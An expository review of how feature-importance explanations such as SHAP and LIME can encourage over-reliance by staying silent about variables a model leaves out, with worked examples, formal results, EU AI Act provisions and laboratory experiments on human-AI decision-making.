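# Over-reliance on model explanations and the neglect of factors the model leaves out

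## What feature-importance explanations are, and what relying on them too much means

Many tools that help people make decisions show a prediction together with the inputs behind it. Suppose a buyer enters an address into a house-price tool, and it predicts a sale price of £250,000. Two bars below the price show how much each input raised the prediction above £200,000, the tool's average prediction over all houses. Floor area added £35,000 and year of construction added £15,000. The buyer has visited the house and noticed damp in the cellar. The tool has no input for damp and would predict the same price if the cellar were dry, so the buyer has to decide what to do with an explanation that leaves the damp out.

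A *model* is a rule that turns inputs into a prediction. A computer usually derives the rule from past cases, here past sales. A *feature* is an input variable that the model uses, and the *prediction* is the model's output, such as a price, a credit score or the probability that a patient has flu. A *feature-importance explanation* assigns each feature a share of one prediction, or of the model's predictions in general. Damp is an *unmodelled variable*, a factor that affects the outcome but that the model does not use. Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023) call such variables "unobservables" in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, which reports an experiment where people estimated house prices with a model's help. The term is a little misleading, since the buyer can observe damp. Knowledge that the person has and the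 model lacks is *private information*.

### From a prediction to a set of bars

The bars on the buyer's screen are a *local* explanation because they explain the prediction for one house. A *global* explanation ranks the features over the whole model, and the two can differ widely. Floor area may drive most of a model's predictions but contribute nothing to the prediction for a house of exactly average size.

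Some models need no separate explanation. If the rule is a fixed number of pounds per square metre plus a fixed number per year of age, the buyer can read it. As Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself." Nobody can read a neural network or a collection of a thousand decision trees like that, so developers add a second program that describes the first one's behaviour afterwards. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, stress that these are two distinct systems and that the second can misdescribe the first. Their example is a credit explanation that cites "employment stability" when the model does not use it.

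Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only the model. Martens and colleagues distinguish why a system denied someone credit from why that person is not creditworthy, and they note that experienced data scientists confuse the two. Similarly, the buyer's bars show how the tool arrived at £250,000, but not whether the house is worth that much.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, one of two methods that recur throughout the research for explaining a model after it has been trained. LIME makes many altered copies of the case being explained, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation.

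The other is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee built on the *Shapley value*, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the features are the players, and the payoff is the gap between this prediction and the average prediction. The share of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of the model's features, $S$ is any group of them that excludes $i$, and bars denote the size of a set. $v(S)$ is the expected prediction for this house when only the features in $S$ are known. It equals the average prediction when no features are known and the actual prediction when all of them are. The square bracket is therefore the change in the expected prediction when feature $i$ joins $S$. The fraction in front is the proportion of all possible orderings in which exactly the members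 of $S$ come before $i$. The formula thus gives the average change in the expected prediction when feature $i$ is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the features one at a time.

The buyer's screen shows two features, so they can be added in only two orders. Suppose the expected price is £230,000 given only the floor area, £210,000 given only the year, and £250,000 given both. Floor area adds £30,000 if it comes first and £40,000 if it comes second, an average of £35,000. The year adds £10,000 if it comes first and £20,000 if it comes second, an average of £15,000.

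In every order the steps begin at the average prediction and end at the actual one. They must therefore sum to the difference, and so must their averages:

$$\sum_{i\in F}\phi_i=f(x)-E[f(z)]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the prediction for this house and $E[f(z)]$ is the average prediction. On the screen, the shares of £35,000 and £15,000 add up to the difference between the £250,000 prediction and the £200,000 average. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They prove that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature shares, only the Shapley formula combines it with two other requirements: a feature's share must not fall when its contribution grows, and a feature absent from the input must get a share of zero. The proof covers only how the total is divided among the features in $F$. Damp is not in $F$, so the bars add up exactly without it.

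For a linear model, $f(x)=b+\sum_j w_jx_j$, with statistically independent features, the formula shrinks to

$$\phi_i=w_i\,(x_i-E[x_i])$$

that is, the coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its mean. Each feature moves the expected prediction by the same amount whatever came before it, so the order stops mattering. If such a model adds £1,500 per square metre and the house is 20 square metres larger than average, floor area gets £30,000. The shares again count from the average prediction. (Lundberg and Lee print the constant $b$ as the starting point at this step, which in general adds up only if one measures every feature from its own mean.) Independence is a convenience that real data seldom grant, because large houses also tend to have more bathrooms. Lundberg and Lee treat it as an optional assumption that simplifies the computation.

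### Too much reliance and too little

Whether the buyer's bars do harm depends on what the buyer does next, and the research on that question keeps trust apart from reliance. Trust is an attitude. Reliance is behaviour: what a person actually does with the output. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experimental papers, point out that a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. The main terms, each with the house as its example, are these:

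| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | Accepting a model's output when it is wrong | The buyer offers £250,000, although the damp makes the house worth far less |
| Under-reliance | Rejecting a model's output when it is right | The buyer of a sound house dismisses an accurate £250,000 because no computer can value a home |
| Appropriate reliance | Following the model when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong, by telling the two apart | The buyer accepts the tool's price for the dry houses and goes below it for the damp one |
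| Automation bias | The tendency to let an automated aid's output replace one's own search for and weighing of information | With a price already on the screen, the buyer never goes down to the cellar |
| Weight on advice | How far a person moves from a first estimate toward the model's: 0 is no movement, 1 is full adoption | The buyer first guesses £210,000, sees £250,000 and settles on £230,000, a weight of 0.5 |

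Automation bias is a tendency that can lead to over-reliance, but over-reliance can also occur without it. For example, a buyer may inspect the cellar carefully, misjudge the damp as harmless and still rely too much on the tool.

Someone can be right most of the time without relying on a model appropriately. If a tool prices 90 of 100 houses correctly, a buyer who accepts every price is right 90 times and over-relies on the tool the other ten times. Raees and Papangelis do not count this as appropriate reliance, because the buyer is merely complying and has not distinguished correct prices from wrong ones. They add that researchers have reached no consensus on how to measure appropriate reliance. This affects how to interpret many of the experiments.

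Weight on advice comes from experiments in which a person gives an estimate, sees the advice and then gives a final answer. It is the final estimate minus the first, divided by the model's estimate minus the first. It suits prices because price predictions are nearly always off by some amount, and calling one "wrong" requires choosing a cut-off. But it does not measure whether the person chose well, since a weight of 0.5 may be too low for a dry house and much too high for a damp one.

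Most of this vocabulary is older than SHAP and LIME and comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines such as autopilots and industrial controllers. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined *misuse* as over-reliance on automation that leads to failures of monitoring or biased decisions, and *disuse* as neglecting or rejecting automation. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

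Lee and See drew on cases like these for the standard account of *calibration*, which holds that trust should match what the system can do. *The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019) applies this idea to automated driving. A driver who distrusts a capable system drives manually and misses out on a safer, more efficient ride, while one who trusts it too much endangers themselves and everyone else on the road.

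The price tool makes calibration a little harder. Unlike the navigation system, which had broken down, it is working as its developers intended. It is still wrong about this house because it cannot take into account something the buyer knows. An overall accuracy figure would not help the buyer much, because they need to know which facts the £250,000 estimate already reflects. The bars in the explanation can show this if the buyer reads them as a list of the tool's inputs. A buyer who thinks they show everything that affects the price will become more confident in the estimate when they should be less confident.

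### Why people and lawmakers ask for explanations

Ribeiro and colleagues make a serious case for showing explanations. They argue that people usually know something about the subject already, and can use that knowledge to accept or reject a prediction once they see the reasons for it. In one demonstration, a program sorted messages from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It sorted 94% of a held-out set correctly, which made it look trustworthy. LIME showed that it was relying on words unrelated to either subject, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group. Anyone who sees that list can tell that the program will fail elsewhere, which they could not tell from the accuracy figure. The check worked because the fault lay in a feature that the program used. Readers would find it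 much harder to notice that a feature was missing from the list.

Explanations also serve purposes other than checking. Martens and colleagues list five purposes, including getting people to adopt a system, justifying its individual decisions and revealing its errors. These can conflict, because an explanation that makes users more willing to accept every prediction helps adoption but makes errors harder to catch.

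People affected by a decision have their own reasons for wanting an explanation. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people who cannot see why an algorithm turned them down for credit, insurance or housing cannot challenge a wrong or unfair decision.

European Union law now addresses both groups. *Article 14* in the European Commission's edition of the AI Act covers the people who oversee "high-risk" systems, which include those used for credit scoring and recruitment. Providers must supply these systems in a form that lets overseers remain aware of the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the article calls automation bias. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available, and to disregard or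 override it. The article requires only awareness of automation bias, and experiments are needed to test whether awareness changes what people do.

*Article 86*, again in the European Commission's edition, lets people demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from an organisation that uses an AI system in a decision affecting them. The explanations must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to decisions that rest on the output of most of the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III, have legal or similarly significant effects, and, in the affected person's view, harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. Such an explanation covers more than a feature-importance chart, because the main elements of a decision can include facts that a human official added.

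The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed Article 14 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety law already regulates. It did not postpone Article 86, which by the wording of the law has applied since 2 August 2026. It is unclear how much practical effect the right in Article 86 has before December 2027, because Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk, was also postponed.

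Neither article prescribes feature-importance explanations or expressly mentions variables that a system leaves out. Article 14 comes closest, by requiring that overseers be able to understand a system's "relevant capacities and limitations". A missing input such as damp seems to be such a limitation, but a provider could supply a full set of SHAP bars without mentioning it.

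## Theory: why an explanation is silent about variables the model lacks

The house-price tool's bars add up whether or not the cellar is damp. An invented market with a known equation makes it easy to see why, and to measure how wrong a total that adds up can be. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, use such a market for experiments in which people forecast demand with an algorithm's help:

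$$D=131+1.6A+0.75B+\varepsilon$$

Here $D$ is the demand for a product and $\varepsilon$ is random noise that averages zero. The algorithm uses only $A$. The person also knows $B$, which is therefore private information. Suppose $A$ is advertising spending in thousands of pounds and $B$ is a score for how prominently shops display the product. Across all products, $A$ averages 50 and $B$ averages 0, and for now the two are unrelated.

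### A forecast that adds up and is wrong

An algorithm trained on enough past products will arrive at the rule $131+1.6A$. This rule gets the effect of advertising exactly right, because good and bad displays are equally common at every level of advertising and their effects cancel out. Its average prediction is 131 + 1.6 × 50 = 211. For a product with $A=80$ it predicts 259. The formula for linear models gives $A$ a share of 1.6 × (80 − 50) = 48. The explanation on the manager's screen reads "average 211, A adds 48", which adds up to the predicted 259.

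The manager has heard that shops are moving this product to the bottom shelf, which puts $B$ at −100. Expected demand is then 131 + 128 − 75 = 184. The forecast is 75 units too high, and the explanation doesn't show this error.

A better explanation method would not help, because the prediction depends on $A$ alone. Moving $B$ from −100 to 100 changes expected demand by 150 units but does not change the prediction. A developer could add a bar for $B$, and as long as $B$ is unrelated to $A$, the Shapley formula would correctly give it a share of zero. But a reader could easily take that zero to mean that shelf display does not affect demand, when it means only that the model does not use shelf display.

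The training data do not contain the answer either. In a second market, display might have no effect on demand, while additional luck changes it by exactly as much as display does in the first. Past records of advertising and sales would look the same in both markets, as would the fitted rule and its explanation, so nobody could use them to tell the markets apart. A developer can use the records to measure how far past forecasts missed and show that as an error band around the 259. A wide band shows the manager that a lot is unaccounted for, but it combines the effects of shelf display and luck, so it doesn't show where to look.

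### When a listed feature stands in for a missing one

Firms probably advertise most heavily the products that shops already display well. Suppose that $B=0.8(A-50)+u$, where $u$ is noise unrelated to $A$. Substituting this into the demand equation gives

$$D=101+2.2A+(0.75u+\varepsilon)$$

The algorithm still has only $A$ as input and now fits a coefficient of 2.2. For $A=80$ it predicts 277, and the average is still 211, so the share of $A$ is 66. Advertising itself accounts for 48 of those units. The other 18 come from display, since a product with $A=80$ has an expected $B$ of 24, and 0.75 × 24 = 18. Advertising has become a *proxy* for display, which means it carries information about display because the two are correlated, but the bar is still labeled $A$.

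Statisticians call the gap between 2.2 and 1.6 *omitted-variable bias*. In a linear model with one feature and one missing variable, it follows a simple rule:

$$\text{fitted coefficient}=\beta_A+\beta_B\,\delta$$

where $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the true coefficients (1.6 and 0.75) and $\delta$ is the amount by which $B$ rises on average when $A$ rises by one (0.8). The bias disappears if the missing variable has no effect or if it does not move with the feature. It can also be large enough to reverse a sign. If firms advertised mainly to rescue badly displayed products, so that $\delta$ was −3, the fitted coefficient would be 1.6 − 2.25 = −0.65, and the explanation would show advertising reducing demand.

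Calling this "bias" is slightly unfair, because an algorithm that lacks $B$ forecasts better with 2.2 than with 1.6. Martens and colleagues note more generally that AI systems often don't need to represent causes and can rely on accurate proxies, while people who read their explanations may expect to learn what drives the outcome.

Proxies also make private information harder to use. Take a product with $A=80$ and $B=24$, the display level expected from its advertising. True expected demand is 277, and the forecast is right. A manager who sees the good display but finds no display bar in the explanation might add 18 units for it and arrive at 295, counting the display twice. For the product on the bottom shelf, the manager should subtract 93 units, because the forecast assumed a display of 24 and the actual value is −100. Subtracting only 75, the effect of a display of −100 relative to an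 average one, would leave the forecast at 202, still too high. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a working paper by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz that found a related mistake among radiologists, who did not account for the correlation between their own information and the AI's predictions.

### Why a share is not a causal effect

Suppose the manager wants to know how many more units another £10,000 of advertising would sell. With a coefficient of 2.2, the explanation suggests 22. If firms choose to advertise products that are already well displayed, extra advertising doesn't change the display and sells only 16 more. If shops give a product a better shelf because they see it advertised, extra advertising also improves the display, and 22 is correct. The past records and the explanation's bar for advertising are the same in both cases.

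*Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, gives a fuller demonstration. It has some authority because it is part of the SHAP software's documentation and Lundberg is one of its authors. Dillon and colleagues simulated 10,000 subscribers to a product, so that they knew every true effect, and trained a model to predict who would renew. The model had eight features, including discounts, advertising and the number of bugs a customer had reported. They withheld two other variables: how much each customer needed the product, and how many bugs the customer had encountered.

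The SHAP values showed that customers who reported more bugs were more likely to renew. In the simulation, reporting a bug had no effect on renewal, and running into one made renewal less likely. Customers who needed the product used it more, so they ran into more bugs and reported them, but they renewed anyway. Discounts slightly raised renewals, but the simulated sales staff gave the largest ones to customers who needed the product least, so the model associated discounts with leaving. Both patterns were useful for forecasting revenue but would have misled someone trying to keep customers.

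Causal statistics can correct some of these errors. Advertising had no effect on renewals in the simulation either, yet it got a positive share because it was correlated with how much customers used the product and how recently it had been upgraded. Because the data included both of those variables, Dillon and colleagues could use double machine learning, which predicts advertising and renewals from the other features and then checks whether the leftover variation in one is correlated with the leftover variation in the other. It found no evidence that advertising mattered (p = 0.85). When they applied it to discounts, it still estimated a large negative effect, because no column in the data recorded need. For such cases they recommend randomised experiments, or natural events that come close to one.

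One feature, the state of the economy, did get a share that matched its causal effect. It was unrelated to every other variable, measured or not. An analyst can check in the data whether a feature is related to the measured variables, but needs knowledge of the business to judge whether it is unrelated to the unmeasured ones.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a hospital case where the same algebra applies. In the mid-1990s a large project set out to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks predicted best. On one data set they scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. A score of 0.5 is guesswork, and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk. Another method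 produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma had a *lower* risk of dying.

The pattern was real. Asthmatic patients who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and according to Caruana and colleagues, the treatment worked so well that these patients died at a lower rate than the general population. The model did not include the treatment, and that omission can make asthma appear protective. In an invented example, if asthma adds 5 percentage points to the risk of death, intensive care subtracts 12, and asthmatic patients are 75 percentage points more likely to receive it, the model will attribute a difference of 5 − 12 × 0.75 = −4 percentage points to asthma.

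This prediction holds only as long as doctors keep treating asthmatic patients this way. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk on the case, says that asthmatics have less risk, "but only if we treat them quickly and aggressively". A hospital that used the prediction to send asthmatics home would take away the treatment that had made it true. An insurer, however, wants to know how patients fare under the usual care, and Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the unrepaired model a good one for that purpose.

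The project's researchers caught the problem because one of their models was readable. They assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, which they could have fixed by, for example, retraining without the asthma feature. But they couldn't see what else might be wrong with the networks, so they chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct that by changing the weight. This is a strong argument for models that people can inspect.

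The rule linked asthma to lower risk but contained nothing about intensive care. To identify the cause, someone had to know that asthma is dangerous in a pneumonia patient and what hospitals do about it. Caruana and colleagues list the 46 features in the data set they analysed two decades later. These features cover medical history, physical examination, laboratory tests and chest X-rays, but not the treatment patients received, so they could not have confirmed the explanation. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner, a second cause that the data did not record. How much each cause contributes to the lower risk is unknown.

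Readability did not reveal every such problem, either. When Caruana and colleagues trained a new readable model on 9,847 of the patients, it found the asthma pattern again and also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk. The original study had not recognised these last two patterns, which are less startling and so presumably easier to overlook. Caruana and colleagues suspect that early and aggressive care explains them too, but say that this needs further investigation.

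Other proxies were even harder to recognise. The new model gave a lower risk to patients who had not been tested for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function. Caruana and colleagues take this to mean that doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy. If so, a feature named after a blood test partly reflects a doctor's impression of the patient, but an explanation would display it as a laboratory value.

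### Outcomes that nobody recorded

The hospitals knew how asthmatic patients fared with intensive care, but hardly anyone had seen how they would fare at home. Such gaps are common. A lender learns whether someone repays a loan only if it grants the loan, and a house too damp to sell has no sale price. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. The data include outcomes only for cases that an earlier decision-maker let through, often for reasons that were not recorded.

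Holstein and colleagues describe the problem in child-welfare hotlines. Call workers decide which reports of possible mistreatment to investigate, and only investigations produce results that can be used to train a model. The model may use administrative records about the family, but not the call itself. The invented figures below give the chance that an investigation would end with the child placed outside the home, assuming that half of the calls in each row sound alarming.

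| Family's record | Calm call | Alarming call | All calls | Investigated calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier reports | 10% | 60% | 35% | 60% |
| Earlier reports | 20% | 70% | 45% | 45% |

Earlier reports raise the true risk by 10 points. Suppose call workers investigate every family with earlier reports, but investigate the others only if the call sounds alarming. The model can then learn only from the last column, where families with earlier reports have a risk 15 points *lower*. An explanation of the model would show earlier reports as a sign of lower risk. For a calm call about a family with no earlier reports, the model would predict a risk of 60% when the true risk is 10%.

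In the demand example, bias arose because display was correlated with advertising in the market as a whole. Here the tone of the call is unrelated to the family's record until call workers choose which cases to investigate, and their choice creates the correlation. Statisticians have methods to correct for selection, but Holstein and colleagues point out that these assume people can observe nothing that the model cannot. That assumption is least plausible where organisations keep a person in charge because the person can hear the call.

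### What the formal results add

In all these examples, the explanation at least described the model correctly. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that explanations of flexible models can't be relied on to do this. They ask only how the prediction would change if one feature of a case changed a little, as someone refused a loan might ask about their income.

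A SHAP value compares the prediction for one case with an average over other cases, which may be quite unlike it. Suppose a neural network uses only advertising, $A$, to predict demand. It predicts 259 at $A=80$, and near that point its prediction rises by 1.6 for each extra unit of advertising. With a single feature, the SHAP value is the prediction minus the average prediction, so if the average is 211, the SHAP value of $A$ is 48. Now suppose a second network makes the same predictions near $A=80$ but predicts much higher demand for products with little advertising, so that its average is 300. The SHAP value of $A$ is then −41, although more advertising would raise this network's prediction by the same amount as before.

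The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, which include SHAP. *Complete* means that the shares add up in the way that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. *Linear* means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of one feature each, every feature gets the share it would get if its function stood alone. Bilodeau and colleagues make two assumptions. The feature must be able to vary around the case in question, with some of the comparison cases lying outside that neighbourhood. And the class of possible models must be rich enough to take whatever shape is needed elsewhere, which neural networks of reasonable size are. Under those conditions, take any test that tries to tell two kinds of local behaviour apart from the share alone:

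$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

*Sensitivity* is the test's chance of detecting a behaviour that is present, and *specificity* is its chance of not reporting one that is absent. Each is calculated for the model on which the test does worst. Someone who ignores the explanation and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both, which already reaches the limit.

A worst-case result may not be typical of the models people use, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For a family of simple curves with one randomly drawn coefficient, they prove that the sign of the share fails to match the curve's direction between a quarter and half of the time. They then trained neural networks on eight standard tabular and image data sets. SHAP came close to random guessing at finding which way to change a feature to raise the prediction and which features the prediction was sensitive to. Some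 simpler methods, including LIME, could do better on simple tables, but no method they tried beat guessing by much on images. They recommend testing the model directly by changing the feature many times and recording the predictions.

The demand explanation fails for a different reason. The theorem does not apply to linear models, and dividing the share of 48 by the 30 units of extra advertising gives 1.6, the value the model uses. Someone who followed Bilodeau and colleagues' advice and tried a thousand values of $A$ would learn everything about the model but nothing about $B$, which the model leaves out. Closing the gap between the explanation and the model does not narrow the gap between the model and the market.

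*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) responds to the theorem with a more pessimistic one, showing that standard attributions fail even for very simple functions with only one group of correlated features. It also criticizes Bilodeau and colleagues for leaving readers without a clear way forward, which seems harsh given their advice to query the model. It shows that assigning shares to groups of features can succeed, but these groups consist of features the model already has.

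Other researchers have addressed missing variables directly. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (2020) uses causal diagrams that allow for hidden common causes, but it explains the algorithm's predictions rather than the real-world outcome. Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2025) study the outcome itself in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*. They calculate a range that should contain the importance a feature would have in an ideal model that also included the missing variables.

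In the demand example, true expected demand for any fixed value of $B$ is a straight line in $A$ with a slope of 1.6. An analyst who lacks $B$ fits a slope of 2.2 and does not know about these lines. Donnelly and colleagues therefore have the analyst collect every model whose error on the data stays below some limit, and report the lowest and highest importance found among them. If the limit is high enough to include the true lines, the range will include 1.6. They prove that the range, after being widened to allow for the limited sample size, contains the true importance with high probability. They also assume that the true lines belong to the type of model the analyst searches.

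The method's weak point is its limit on prediction error, which Donnelly and colleagues leave to practitioners to choose. The line for $B=-100$ lies 75 units below the line for an average display and predicts most products badly, so the limit has to be high to include it, but a high limit also lets in many other models and widens the range. To choose a limit, the analyst must already have an idea of how much is missing, and the result does not show what is missing. The method can still prevent an unwarranted conclusion. In a credit data set from FICO, the company known for its credit scores, the percentage of a borrower's accounts that carried a balance looked clearly important when it was the only feature, but its range included zero once Donnelly and colleagues added more features.

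*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) considers cases that look the same to an algorithm but that an expert can tell apart. For example, all products with $A=80$ get the same forecast. If a manager gives some of them higher forecasts and those products then sell better, the manager must be using information that the algorithm lacks. A company can therefore test for such private information, provided that it records the outcomes. The test would be hard to apply to the hotline, because nobody learns how the calls that workers turned away would have ended.

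### What a reader can notice from a short list

However, a short list of features can help informed readers notice what the model lacks, because they can compare the list with what they know. A buyer who sees bars only for floor area and year of construction can tell that the tool has no input for damp. Without the list, they might have assumed that it did. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that telling people which variables an algorithm used, but not how it worked, reduced their prediction errors by 25%.

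This works only if the reader knows that the list is complete. Caruana and colleagues also built a model of hospital readmissions with 3,956 features, and explained individual predictions by showing the six terms that added most to a patient's risk. A factor missing from those six may rank seventh or lower, or may not be in the model at all. People who use such tools at work often cannot tell which. Call workers in studies that Holstein and colleagues cite were unsure what information their model had, and wanted more help from the screen in finding out.

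The reader also needs an independent idea of what affects the outcome. A statistics blog post, notstatschat's *Are predictive models enough?* (2026), recommends using causal graphs, which have arrows from causes to effects, to work out "what variables you need that you don't have". It notes that people who build predictive models commonly start from the variables they do have. Someone reading an explanation can fall into the same habit, because the bars show only the model's variables and the reader has to recall any missing causes. The pneumonia researchers avoided this because the rule contradicted something well known about asthma. If the model had lacked an asthma feature, no odd rule would have appeared, and they would have had to think of asthma unprompted.

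Finally, and this is probably the hardest part, the reader must judge how much the listed features already reflect the missing variable. The demand manager would need to know how strongly display affects sales and how closely it follows advertising. The house buyer has the same problem with the £15,000 that the tool added for year of construction. If newer houses are usually drier, some of that £15,000 is a premium for a dry cellar, and a buyer who has found damp should subtract that premium as well as the cost of the damp.

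## Laboratory experiments: do explanations help people catch a model's errors?

A buyer who sees bars for only two features could notice that the tool leaves out damp. We need experiments to find out whether people do notice such omissions. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. They registered their hypotheses before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick a favorable comparison afterwards.

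### The apartment with three bathrooms

Participants all saw the same apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side, with eight facts about each: bedrooms, bathrooms, total rooms, floor area, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. One group had no model. The others all got the same prediction for each apartment, rounded to the nearest $100,000, and only the presentation of the model differed. Some had a model that used all eight facts, and others had one that used only bathrooms and floor area. Within each of these two groups, half saw the model's coefficients and half saw a black box.

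The first experiment had 1,250 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They practised on ten apartments and learned the actual prices. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the two-feature model's coefficients guessed its predictions most accurately, so they understood the model better. But on ordinary apartments, they followed their model no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs. On average, participants would have been more accurate if they had accepted the model's price unchanged.

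The researchers invented the last apartment, which had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. Both models add $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, so they counted $1,050,000 for the bathrooms and $726,000 for the floor area. In ordinary apartments, a second or third bathroom probably goes with other things that buyers pay for, which would make the number of bathrooms a proxy for them. A one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms is unlikely to have those things, and neither model took the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms into account.

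Everyone could see the number of bedrooms, but the two-feature model did not use it. The eight-feature model had a coefficient for bedrooms and lacked only the ratio. With both models, people who saw the coefficients corrected the inflated price less than people who saw a black box (p = 0.003). The apartment was fictional and so had no true price, but people without a model gave lower estimates than people with one. The length of the feature list did not strongly affect how well people detected the mistake, so seeing that a model uses only two features apparently does not prompt people to consider the other six.

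The results were less clear for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. All the groups stayed about equally close to the model's prediction, but people who saw coefficients were further from the actual price. People without a model did better on this apartment than people with one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, closer to those in the rest of the United States. The results were much the same, so unfamiliarity with New York prices doesn't explain them.

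The researchers suspected two causes. A screen full of coefficients may distract people from the apartment itself. Participants may also have been influenced by their earlier guess of the model's prediction, which they could see while setting their own price. Those who knew the coefficients had guessed the inflated prediction fairly accurately, so they started from a high number. Those with a black box had guessed too low, apparently because they wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, and this lower guess may have led them to a more sensible price.

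In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all twelve apartments before they heard about any model. They then saw the model's prediction beside their own estimate, which they could revise. This time, people who saw the coefficients corrected the model's errors on the unusual apartments as well as anyone else. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that pricing the apartments first helped people notice the strange layouts. This is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because the step where people guessed the model's prediction was also dropped. People gave about the same weight to predictions from the transparent two-feature model and the eight-feature black box. Believing that the predictions came from a human expert rather than a model also made no difference.

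A pilot for this experiment showed that people's first estimates may not be independent of the model. For each apartment in turn, people gave a first estimate, saw the model's prediction and revised their estimate. Those who saw the two-feature model's coefficients soon gave first estimates that were closer to predictions they had not yet seen, probably because they had learned the model's prices per bathroom and per square foot. A buyer who has used the house-price tool on twenty houses may likewise start to price the next one the way the tool does.

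The fourth experiment tested whether people were overlooking the odd layouts. Its 800 participants all had the two-feature model and didn't have to guess its predictions. Half of them saw a red message beside two apartments, saying that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and asking them to take it into account. Without the message, people who saw coefficients again corrected the price less than people with a black box. The message led people to correct more and nearly removed the gap between the coefficient and black-box groups.

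The message named the facts that the model failed to combine. The researchers could write it because they had designed the apartments to expose that fault. For real use, they suggest training a second model to flag unusual cases. It could flag a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, since both numbers are in the data, but it couldn't flag a house as unusual for being damp if nobody had recorded the damp.

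### What an explanation adds to a prediction

Every model in these experiments gave people a prediction, which can improve their answers even without an explanation. To measure what an explanation adds, researchers need one group with no AI, one with predictions only, and one with predictions and explanations. Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues made this comparison in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021). Their 300 participants judged either whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years or whether someone had a high income. Each person made 50 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

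The explanations were *anchors*, rules that specify which features are enough to settle a prediction. For example, a rule might be that the model predicts "will reoffend" for a defendant with many earlier offences, whatever their other features. Like a set of bars, such a rule covers only the features in the model.

On the income task, people with AI predictions were more accurate than people without them. Adding explanations made no significant further difference (p = 0.28). On the reoffending task, accuracy did not differ significantly among the three groups. Participants followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some sense of when to doubt it, but explanations didn't improve that sense. Only 14 of the 200 people who had AI help were more accurate than the AI, and ten of them had seen no explanation. Alufaisan and colleagues point out that without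 the prediction-only group, they could have credited the explanations with an improvement that came from the predictions.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, identified another problem with earlier experiments. In many of them, the AI was far better at the task than the people. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. An explanation that made people defer to the AI more would have looked like a success there, even if it didn't help them tell when the AI was wrong.

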